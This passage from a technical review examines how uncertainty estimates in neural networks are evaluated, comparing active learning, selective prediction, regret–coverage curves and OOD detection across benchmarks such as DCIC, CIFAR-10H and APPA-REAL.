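Paplhám and colleagues tested the argument directly by letting the true regret choose the labels. They used datasets with several human labels per image, so they could calculate the current network's regret on every image in the pool. On seven DCIC datasets, they started with 500 labelled images and added the 500 with the highest log-loss regret in each of eight rounds (half as many on Benthic). The table gives test accuracy for networks that learned from one label per image:

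| Dataset | Mean over rounds, random | Mean over rounds, true regret | Last round, random | Last round, true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 65.3% | 60.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| MiceBone | 77.1% | 77.5% | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| Pig | 51.0% | 47.7% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Plankton | 87.2% | 85.6% | 87.5% | 89.9% |
| Treeversity#1 | 77.2% | 74.1% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| Treeversity#6 | 76.2% | 73.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
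| Turkey | 81.7% | 80.9% | 82.9% | 85.5% |

Selecting examples by true regret did worse than random choice on six of the seven datasets, as judged by the usual measure, the mean over all rounds. When the networks learned from the full vote shares instead, it stayed within 3% of random choice. Standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons across both kinds of training. So on these datasets, a method that estimated regret perfectly would usually have lost to one that ignored the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

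The true regret did better in the last two columns, where it finished ahead of random choice on five datasets. Selecting images by true regret evidently worked badly in the early rounds and better later. A network with few labels probably needs typical examples first, and the images with the highest regret are often unusual. *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025), on predicting blood flow, reports a similar pattern. Random choice was best with up to 32 training examples, and the uncertainty-based and other selection strategies were better with 64 and 128. Which score works best can therefore depend on the labeling budget.

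The DCIC test also had a mismatch, because it chose images by log-loss regret but measured accuracy. A network can have high log-loss regret on an image it already classifies correctly. On APPA-REAL, where networks estimate how old a face looks, both the regret and the final measure used absolute error in years. When the networks learned from the full distribution of votes, choosing images by true regret worked better than choosing at random for all 14 methods tested, and choosing by the method's own epistemic or total uncertainty worked better still for ten of them. A deep ensemble's average error was 6.32 years with random choice, 6.12 with true regret and 6.09 with its own epistemic estimate. When the networks learned from one label per face, however, true regret worked better than the method's own epistemic estimate for ten of the 14.

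Paplhám and colleagues also chose images by their true aleatoric uncertainty. This worked worse than random choice for all 14 methods on APPA-REAL, and on all seven DCIC datasets with one label per image. Active learning can therefore show that an "epistemic" estimate mostly measures noise, even though an accurate estimate does not reliably lead to better results.

Dale and colleagues tried to improve the estimate by calibrating it. They trained models to predict properties of materials from data that left out, for example, all compounds containing fluorine, then used the uncertainty estimates to select which of the missing compounds to add. Selecting with calibrated estimates generally required no less data than selecting with uncalibrated ones or at random. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because they calibrated on familiar materials, which could make the estimates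 worse on unfamiliar ones. One of their two corrections was also linear, and a linear correction with a positive slope does not change which inputs have the highest uncertainty.

Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) argue in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* that poor calibration harms the choice of inputs. Their method first selects the inputs with the highest estimated calibration error, and they report lower error than with other scores. But the gain comes from a new way of choosing inputs, so it does not show that calibrating an uncertainty estimate makes it a better score.

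### Networks, batches and biased data

Methods often differ in how well their networks predict, whatever data they receive, so final error shows little about how well an uncertainty estimate selects examples to label. On APPA-REAL, the evidential network PostNet had an average error of 10.89 years when examples were selected at random and 8.24 years when they were selected using its own epistemic estimate. The deep ensemble's epistemic estimate reduced its error by only 0.23 years, but its final error was still more than two years lower than PostNet's. Improvement over random selection is a better measure of the estimate, though it also depends on how much room the network has to improve.

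Most experiments label inputs in batches, because retraining after every label takes too long. In the earlier example of a drug that works for everyone or for no one, all ten patients in a batch get a high score, but their outcomes reveal no more about the drug than one patient's would. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, found that choosing inputs at random, with higher-scoring inputs more likely to be chosen, worked better than taking the top scorers. Redundancy within batches may have hurt the true regret's results on DCIC, although batches for the standard scores that beat it were also made up of top scorers.

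Batch size also determines how often the model can learn from its choices. *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (2026) studies a search for effective biological perturbations with a budget of 2,048 experiments, including 128 initial ones. The remaining 1,920 allow 120 rounds of feedback in batches of 16, but only 15 in batches of 128.

Choosing which examples to label also biases the training data. Suppose 10% of a large pool is hard, with an average loss of 1.0, and the rest is easy, with an average loss of 0.1, so the average over the pool is 0.19. If half the labelled examples are hard, the labelled set's average is 0.55, and training puts too much emphasis on hard inputs. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) removes this bias by weighting the examples. Hard inputs are five times as common in the labelled set as in the pool, so each gets a weight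 of about 0.2. Easy ones get about 1.8, which brings the weighted average back to 0.19.

The correction clearly improved linear regression, but for Bayesian neural networks it made no difference or made predictions slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that overfitting makes the training loss too low, while the larger share of hard examples makes it too high, so the two errors partly cancel. Active learning can therefore act as regularisation. Some of its advantage over random choice may come from this regularisation rather than from a good uncertainty estimate. The size of the effect may depend on how the training recipe already limits overfitting.

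### Replications

Published results often disagree about whether active learning works. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) describes a study in which choosing uncertain inputs did worse than random choice for most of the experiment. It also reports that the accuracy of random choice has differed by up to 13% between studies that used the same dataset and settings. Comparisons with random results copied from another paper are therefore unreliable.

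Gonsior and colleagues found similar contradictions in earlier surveys. Three surveys favoured uncertainty-based scores, but each recommended a different one, and two more found that other approaches worked better. When Lu and colleagues repeated a large 2021 benchmark in 2023, their results differed markedly from the original, and more than half the strategies had no significant advantage over random choice. To find out why such studies disagree, Gonsior and colleagues ran a grid of more than 4.6 million combinations of settings. The way a programmer implemented a strategy had a surprisingly large influence on the results.

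Too few repetitions are another cause. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) ran every method 50 times, then ranked the methods using only three randomly drawn runs of each. On one dataset, a method's rank differed by 4.7 places between two such draws, but the ranking averaged over all datasets changed little. Averaging may also explain why leaving out any one of four runs hardly changed the overall ranking in *nnActive* (2025), a benchmark on 3D medical scans.

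The choice of initial labeled examples also adds variation to the results. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) compared methods on two image collections, using five different sets of initial labels. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1 to 2.5%, enough to make a method look better by luck. When results were averaged over 25 runs, no method was clearly better than the others.

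### When the result bears on the estimate

Defenders of active learning as a test can reply that it measures whether the estimate helps someone spend a labelling budget well, which is what matters in practice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* supports this view by deriving uncertainty from the decision at hand, so people making different decisions may need different measures. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises its definition of epistemic uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty after collecting data by a given policy and updating the model in a given way. Similarly, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever experiments can reduce.

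Under these definitions, active learning is much closer to a direct test. But it checks only which inputs the model chose, not whether the predicted reductions in loss were the right size. A tester could check the size by recording the predicted reduction before obtaining each label and comparing it, over many labels, with the actual reduction after retraining.

If epistemic uncertainty means regret at a single input, an active learning result is informative only when the network, training recipe, starting sets and batch size are held fixed and only the score varies. The experiment also needs many repetitions. If choosing inputs by the score then consistently beats choosing them at random, the estimate contains information about which labels help. Losing to random choice is ambiguous, because the score may be high for inputs with noisy labels or may correctly pick out rare inputs with high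 regret. Having several people label the chosen inputs can help distinguish these cases, since they will often disagree if the labels are noisy.

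## Whether the tests agree on which methods are good

Tests that measure different things can still rank the same methods highest if some methods are better at everything. Researchers check this by running several tests on the same trained networks and comparing the rankings. One of these tests is usually selective prediction, in which the model abstains on its most uncertain inputs.

### Abstaining by loss or by regret

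Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is its average loss on those inputs. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. If the uncertainty score is good, the risk falls quickly as the model abstains more often, so the area under the curve is small.

Paplhám and colleagues also draw a regret–coverage curve, which replaces the loss on each input with the regret. Regret is the part of the expected loss that better knowledge would remove. One label per input is enough to estimate the risk curve, but estimating the regret curve requires the true probabilities or many labels per input.

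A more accurate network has a smaller area under either curve, even if its uncertainty score is useless. To judge the score separately, one normalises the area:

normalised area = (area for the score − area for the best order) / (area for a random order − area for the best order)

The result is 0 for the best possible order, 1 for a random order, and more than 1 for an order worse than random.

Suppose a network estimates the probability of "cat" for five photographs, and we know the true probabilities. The last three columns are in nats:

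| Photograph | True probability | Prediction | Aleatoric uncertainty | Regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Close-up | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Odd angle | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Very blurred | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Blurred | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

If the network may abstain on two photographs, ordering by expected loss rejects the two blurred ones, while ordering by regret rejects the one taken from an odd angle and the close-up. Averaged over all five levels of coverage, ordering by expected loss gives a normalised regret area of 0.81, only a little better than a random order. Ordering by regret gives a normalised risk area of 1.21, which is worse than random. Both scores are exact, so each does poorly only because the test measures the other quantity.

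The right order depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. If every abstention carries the same fixed penalty, the model should abstain when its expected loss exceeds that penalty, a rule that goes back to Chow (1970). If the input goes to an expert who knows the true probabilities, regret is the right criterion. The expert cannot remove the aleatoric uncertainty, so a referral reduces the expected loss only by the regret. For the very blurred photograph, the expert would also say 50%, so the referral fee would be wasted.

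*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* proves that if a Bayesian model's loss is measured relative to a perfectly informed predictor, the model should abstain when its expected regret exceeds the penalty for abstaining. In the paper's example, the model learns a line from ten points, mostly near x = 0, where the noise variance is 2.66. A rule that abstains when expected squared loss exceeds 2 abstains at x = 0, although most of the data are nearby. A rule that abstains when expected regret exceeds 1 answers there and abstains far from the data.

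### Limits on both loss and regret

Some users care about both quantities. Suppose someone wants the model to answer as many inputs as possible while its average loss and its average regret each stay below a limit. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is to answer an input when

(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × regret ≤ τ

Here both uncertainties are the true values, λ is between 1/2 and 1, and the limits determine λ and the threshold τ. An answered input's aleatoric uncertainty counts only towards the limit on loss, but its regret counts towards both limits, so regret never gets the smaller weight. Setting λ to 1/2 orders inputs by expected loss, and setting it to 1 orders them by regret. The same form of rule is optimal if the user fixes the coverage and minimises loss or regret under a limit on the other.

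Applied to the five photographs, with two rejections each time, the rule gives:

| λ | Rejected photographs | Average loss on the rest | Average regret on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Blurred, very blurred | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 3/4 | Blurred, odd angle | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 1 | Odd angle, close-up | 0.50 | 0.07 |

If the limits are 0.35 nats for loss and 0.10 for regret, only the middle rule meets both, and no choice of four photographs would meet them.

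The theorem assumes that ties between inputs have zero probability. This assumption fails under the 0–1 loss, because the regret is zero on every input for which the model picks the best label. The best rule may then have to accept some of the tied inputs at random.

The theorem also gives a reason to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A method that estimated both well could serve any of these users by changing the weights, but a method that estimated only their sum could serve only users who care about loss alone.

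### How the methods rank

Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL, and 15 on eight DCIC datasets, with the annotators' votes as the true probabilities. Every test used the same networks, except active learning, which has to retrain them. Each method was represented by its epistemic estimate. They compared the resulting rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Where two figures appear, they are for OOD images that resemble the training data (near) and for very different ones (far):

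| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and OOD detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| OOD detection and active learning | 0.34 / 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much between training runs to be useful. On the others, the ranking was fairly stable, so random variation in training does not explain its low agreement with OOD detection and active learning.

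The small number of methods is a more serious limitation. With 14 methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not significantly different from zero, so the true agreement across all methods could be moderate. A single method can also change the correlation considerably. NatPN, an evidential network, came last in both OOD detection and regret on CIFAR-10H. Without it, the correlation between regret and near OOD detection would fall from 0.18 to −0.03. The low agreement is more convincing because it recurs on most datasets, though APPA-REAL is a partial exception.

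The individual ranks on CIFAR-10H show how large the disagreements are. SWAG, one of the methods below, approximates the posterior by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training.

| Method | Near OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction (log loss) | Regret (log loss) | Regret (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
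| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Variational inference | 9 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 |

The deep ensemble looks best if judged only by OOD detection and active learning, but it ranks in the lower half by log-loss regret. Variational inference ranks fourth by log-loss regret and last in active learning.

The evidential network ranks first only after normalisation, which removes the effect of prediction quality. Its predictions were poor, and before normalisation its regret area was 0.814 nats, the worst of all 14 methods, compared with 0.136 for the deep ensemble. Its uncertainty score sorts its own errors well, but the network has far more error overall. The unnormalised area is the better measure for choosing a complete system, and the normalised area is better for studying the uncertainty estimate itself.

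The same network falls from first to 13th when the Brier score replaces the log loss. Over all 14 methods, the regret rankings under these two losses correlate at only 0.42. Changing the loss can therefore reorder the methods almost as much as changing the task, so calling a method good at identifying regret makes little sense without naming the loss.

Paplhám and colleagues also compared 31 active-learning experiments on CIFAR-10 that retrained the same kind of network and differed only in the score used to choose the images. Experiments with higher accuracy also had lower average regret, with a correlation of 0.76 under the log loss and 0.98 under the Brier score. But accuracy was much less closely related to how well the retrained networks' epistemic estimates ranked inputs by their remaining regret (0.17 and 0.47). Success in active learning therefore doesn't show that a network's epistemic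 estimates identify where it is still wrong.

### Why selective prediction agrees with regret

Selective prediction and regret agree closely, despite the example with five photographs, because the data rarely contain such cases. For networks trained on single labels, regret made up 69% of the expected loss on CIFAR-10H, and ranking the images by expected loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by regret (a correlation of 0.99). Any score that does well on one test will therefore do well on the other.

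Training on the annotators' votes instead of single labels weakens the link between loss and regret. It brings the predictions closer to the vote shares, so a larger part of the remaining loss is aleatoric. Across the DCIC datasets, regret's median share of the expected loss fell from 59% to 37%, and the correlation between loss and regret fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

On one of these datasets, Treeversity#6, how well the two tests agreed depended on the labels. With single labels, regret made up 59% of the loss and the tests ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. With vote shares, regret made up 23% of the loss and the correlation was 0.25, although the regret ranking was still stable between training runs. Selective prediction can therefore be a good substitute for the regret test with one set of networks and a poor one with another, even when the images are the same.

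This also limits what existing results on selective prediction can show. A high score might reflect a good estimate of regret, a good estimate of noise, or data in which regret and noise are correlated.

### Whether methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested 19 methods on 13 tasks and concluded that none of them separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For the twelve methods that output a second-order distribution, they used the entropy formula to split total uncertainty into these two parts. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. If two estimates put the inputs in almost the same order, the second adds little information.

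Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet. Networks have less opportunity to learn about ambiguous images, so both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should be higher for them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by correlating disagreement among human annotators with the networks' epistemic uncertainty. They got at most 0.45, and attributed the rest of the observed correlation to the formulas.

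Paplhám and colleagues dispute the inference. On CIFAR-10H, they could calculate each network's true aleatoric uncertainty and true regret, which correlated at 0.87. On DCIC, the correlation was as high as 0.62. If a network errs mostly on ambiguous images, its estimates of the two quantities should be highly correlated. The deep ensemble's estimates correlated at 0.77 on CIFAR-10H, below the 0.87 for the true quantities.

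This reply weakens the argument from correlation but does not show that the methods succeed. Its evidence also comes from different datasets, and nobody has measured the true correlation on ImageNet with this method. The figure of 0.45 may well be too low, because errors in the networks' epistemic estimates would reduce it.

Other results from the same benchmark are less favourable to the methods. On CIFAR-10H, the estimate labelled "aleatoric" ranked the images by log-loss regret better than the one labelled "epistemic" for 13 of the 14 methods (all but DDU), though the differences were mostly small. The evidential network came first by this measure, but its two estimates had a correlation of 0.999, so its success cannot come from separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

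A fairer test is whether having both estimates helps. Paplhám and colleagues let each method combine its two estimates with any weights and measured how far the result fell short of the best possible trade-offs between coverage, loss and regret. This shortfall, which they call the Pareto gap, is 0 for the best possible rules and 1 for a random order. The test could reveal little on most datasets, because loss and regret order the inputs similarly there, which makes a single score nearly optimal. On two DCIC datasets where the orders clearly differ, Pig and Treeversity#6, the typical gaps were 0.40 and 0.28. These were only 4% and 9% smaller than with a method's best single estimate, even though the researchers chose the weights on the test images.

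Current methods therefore seem to gain little from separate estimates even where accurate ones would help. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and Paplhám and colleagues call for more of this kind. Most existing data cannot show whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest building the pair from different methods instead. In their tests, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance recognised corrupted ImageNet images best. Its score was unrelated to disagreement among annotators and had a correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's uncertainty. The low correlation makes the combination look promising, but does not show that either score's values are correct. The detector was trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

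### Matching the measure to the task

If no method is best on every task, one option is to choose a different uncertainty measure for each. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* develops this approach for measures that use the same second-order distribution and differ only in the loss.

For selective prediction, the paper proves that the best order for accepting inputs is by expected loss, lowest first. The area under the curve averages the loss over all levels of coverage, so inputs accepted earlier count at more levels and have more weight. With three inputs, the first has weight 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, the second 1/2 + 1/3 and the third 1/3. When the true expected loss is unknown, the model should use its estimate of total uncertainty under the task's loss. Experiments with random forests on a dataset of forest types agreed with this.

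Researchers often treat a steep risk–coverage curve as a sign that an epistemic uncertainty estimate is good. This is a mistake, because the curve tests how well an estimate ranks inputs by expected error, which also depends on the aleatoric uncertainty that an accurate epistemic estimate leaves out.

For active learning, the paper recommends the epistemic measure based on the 0–1 loss, which is zero when every member of an ensemble gives the same label the highest probability. Suppose two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99. Their mutual information is positive, but the 0–1 measure is zero because "cat" is the most probable label for both. The paper argues that labeling an example helps most when the members' top labels differ, and on its image datasets, active learning with this measure needed the fewest labels.

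The active-learning results of Paplhám and colleagues on CIFAR-10 only weakly support this recommendation. Of the nine methods with separate estimates under the two losses, seven reached higher average accuracy with the 0–1 measure than with mutual information. But six of those seven gained less than one percentage point, which is about the size of the variation between training runs.

Choosing a measure for OOD detection is harder, because the result depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester uses. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, for example, DDU was the worst of 18 methods at detecting mildly corrupted ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 0.675. In the benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues, it was the best of 14 at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from very different images, with an AUROC of 0.935. The two benchmarks also used different networks and training data, which may explain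 part of the difference.

### Simple baselines

Several large comparisons found that elaborate uncertainty methods did no better than an ordinary network's confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from four research communities that aim to detect a classifier's errors but had rarely tested their methods against one another's. The test data included tissue samples, wildlife photographs and corrupted images. The best method overall was to use a single network's highest predicted probability as the confidence score.

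Jaeger and colleagues also explain why earlier studies could miss this. Many used AUROC to measure how well a score separates a network's errors from its correct answers. But some uncertainty methods change the network, which changes the errors to be detected. A method that makes the network less accurate may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC. They therefore recommend the unnormalised area under the risk–coverage curve, because it also counts the extra errors.

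Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, found much the same on seven tabular datasets. For a deep ensemble of ten networks, the highest average probability and the total uncertainty both detected errors with an AUROC of 0.798, while the epistemic estimate reached 0.748. They created unfamiliar inputs by dividing the data by one feature, for example training on men's records and testing on women's. The epistemic estimate detected these inputs with an AUROC of 0.579. The distance to the ten nearest training examples with the same label, measured without using the network, reached 0.639.

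The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues adds newer methods, and its results are more mixed. A single network was highly competitive in selective prediction on ImageNet, but deep ensembles and some credal methods clearly beat it at detecting very unfamiliar images. In active learning on tabular data, no method beat an ordinary network that chose the inputs with the smallest difference between its two highest probabilities, and most did not beat one trained on randomly chosen inputs. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did best, but mainly because they predict better. Even when trained on randomly chosen images, they matched the ordinary network using its best strategy for choosing images.

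The strong results for plain confidence in error detection are to be expected, because the network's highest probability directly estimates the probability that the chosen label is correct, and the expected 0–1 loss is one minus that probability. An epistemic estimate can help only indirectly, by making the network's probability more accurate. These comparisons are good evidence for trying plain confidence first to catch errors, but weak evidence against epistemic estimates in general, because error detection does not require one.

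### The dispute over task-based evaluation

These disagreements have led some researchers to reject the idea that an uncertainty estimate can be good in itself. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines a model's uncertainty for a given decision and loss as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's predictions. No measure is therefore correct for every decision, since this uncertainty is the variance when the decision is to predict a number under squared loss, and the entropy when it is to state probabilities under log loss.

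*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* takes a similar view, concluding that researchers have to judge uncertainty estimates by their use in other tasks because true uncertainty is unobserved. Hofman and colleagues likewise designed *probly* to evaluate uncertainty in the context of a task rather than as a single abstract property. The practical argument for this position is strong. A hospital doesn't need an accurate estimate for its own sake, and if the estimate leads to better referrals, it is hard to say what else the hospital should want.

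The opposing argument is that an estimate with a name and a unit has a definite meaning, so someone should check whether its values are right. In a Bayesian model, a mutual information of 0.15 nats means that the expected regret under the model is 0.15 nats. A clinic that refers patients above a threshold, as in the earlier simulation, relies on the size of this number, even if the estimate did well at detecting photographs of house numbers. Users may also face decisions that no benchmark anticipated. And a method can succeed at a task for reasons other than accurate uncertainty estimates, as the ensembles did in active learning. Jaeger and colleagues make a related complaint about OOD detection, where the stated goal of many papers is to detect a classifier's failures, but the experiments test whether a score detects unfamiliar images.

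In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* states that a model's beliefs may not match reality, and that evaluating them requires an external reference, such as observed outcomes or a known distribution. It treats the model's uncertainty and its performance as separate. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* combines them by adding a bias term to the risk, which makes the external check part of the definition. Paplhám and colleagues, who designed the regret test, also conclude that researchers should state which decision an estimate is meant to support.

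The main remaining dispute is whether success in a task is enough to show that an uncertainty estimate is good. A direct test is still needed once we know which decision the estimate will inform, because that decision determines which quantity the test should use, and an estimate of that quantity can be right or wrong. The quantity is regret when the model refers cases to a well-informed expert, and expected loss when it abstains for a fixed penalty.

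Regret is not a neutral standard either, because it depends on the loss. The evidential network fell from first to 13th place when the loss changed. Like AUROC, the area under the regret–coverage curve depends only on the order of the estimates, so the clinic would still need to test their size, for example with second-order calibration.

Regret also includes errors caused by the network's limits, so Paplhám and colleagues call it "operational" epistemic uncertainty. In their active-learning experiment with randomly chosen images, the average regret on CIFAR-10H fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000, so a lack of data caused much of it. It is unknown how much of the remainder comes from the network's design or training.

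This matters when a test compares regret with a Bayesian estimate, which normally assumes that the model can represent the truth. In the earlier example of a pattern that the network cannot represent, more labels would not reduce the regret of 0.40 nats. An estimate of zero is therefore correct if epistemic uncertainty means the uncertainty that more data would remove, but badly wrong if it means regret. Zero is the useful number for deciding whether to buy more labels, and 0.40 is the useful number for deciding whether to rely on the prediction.
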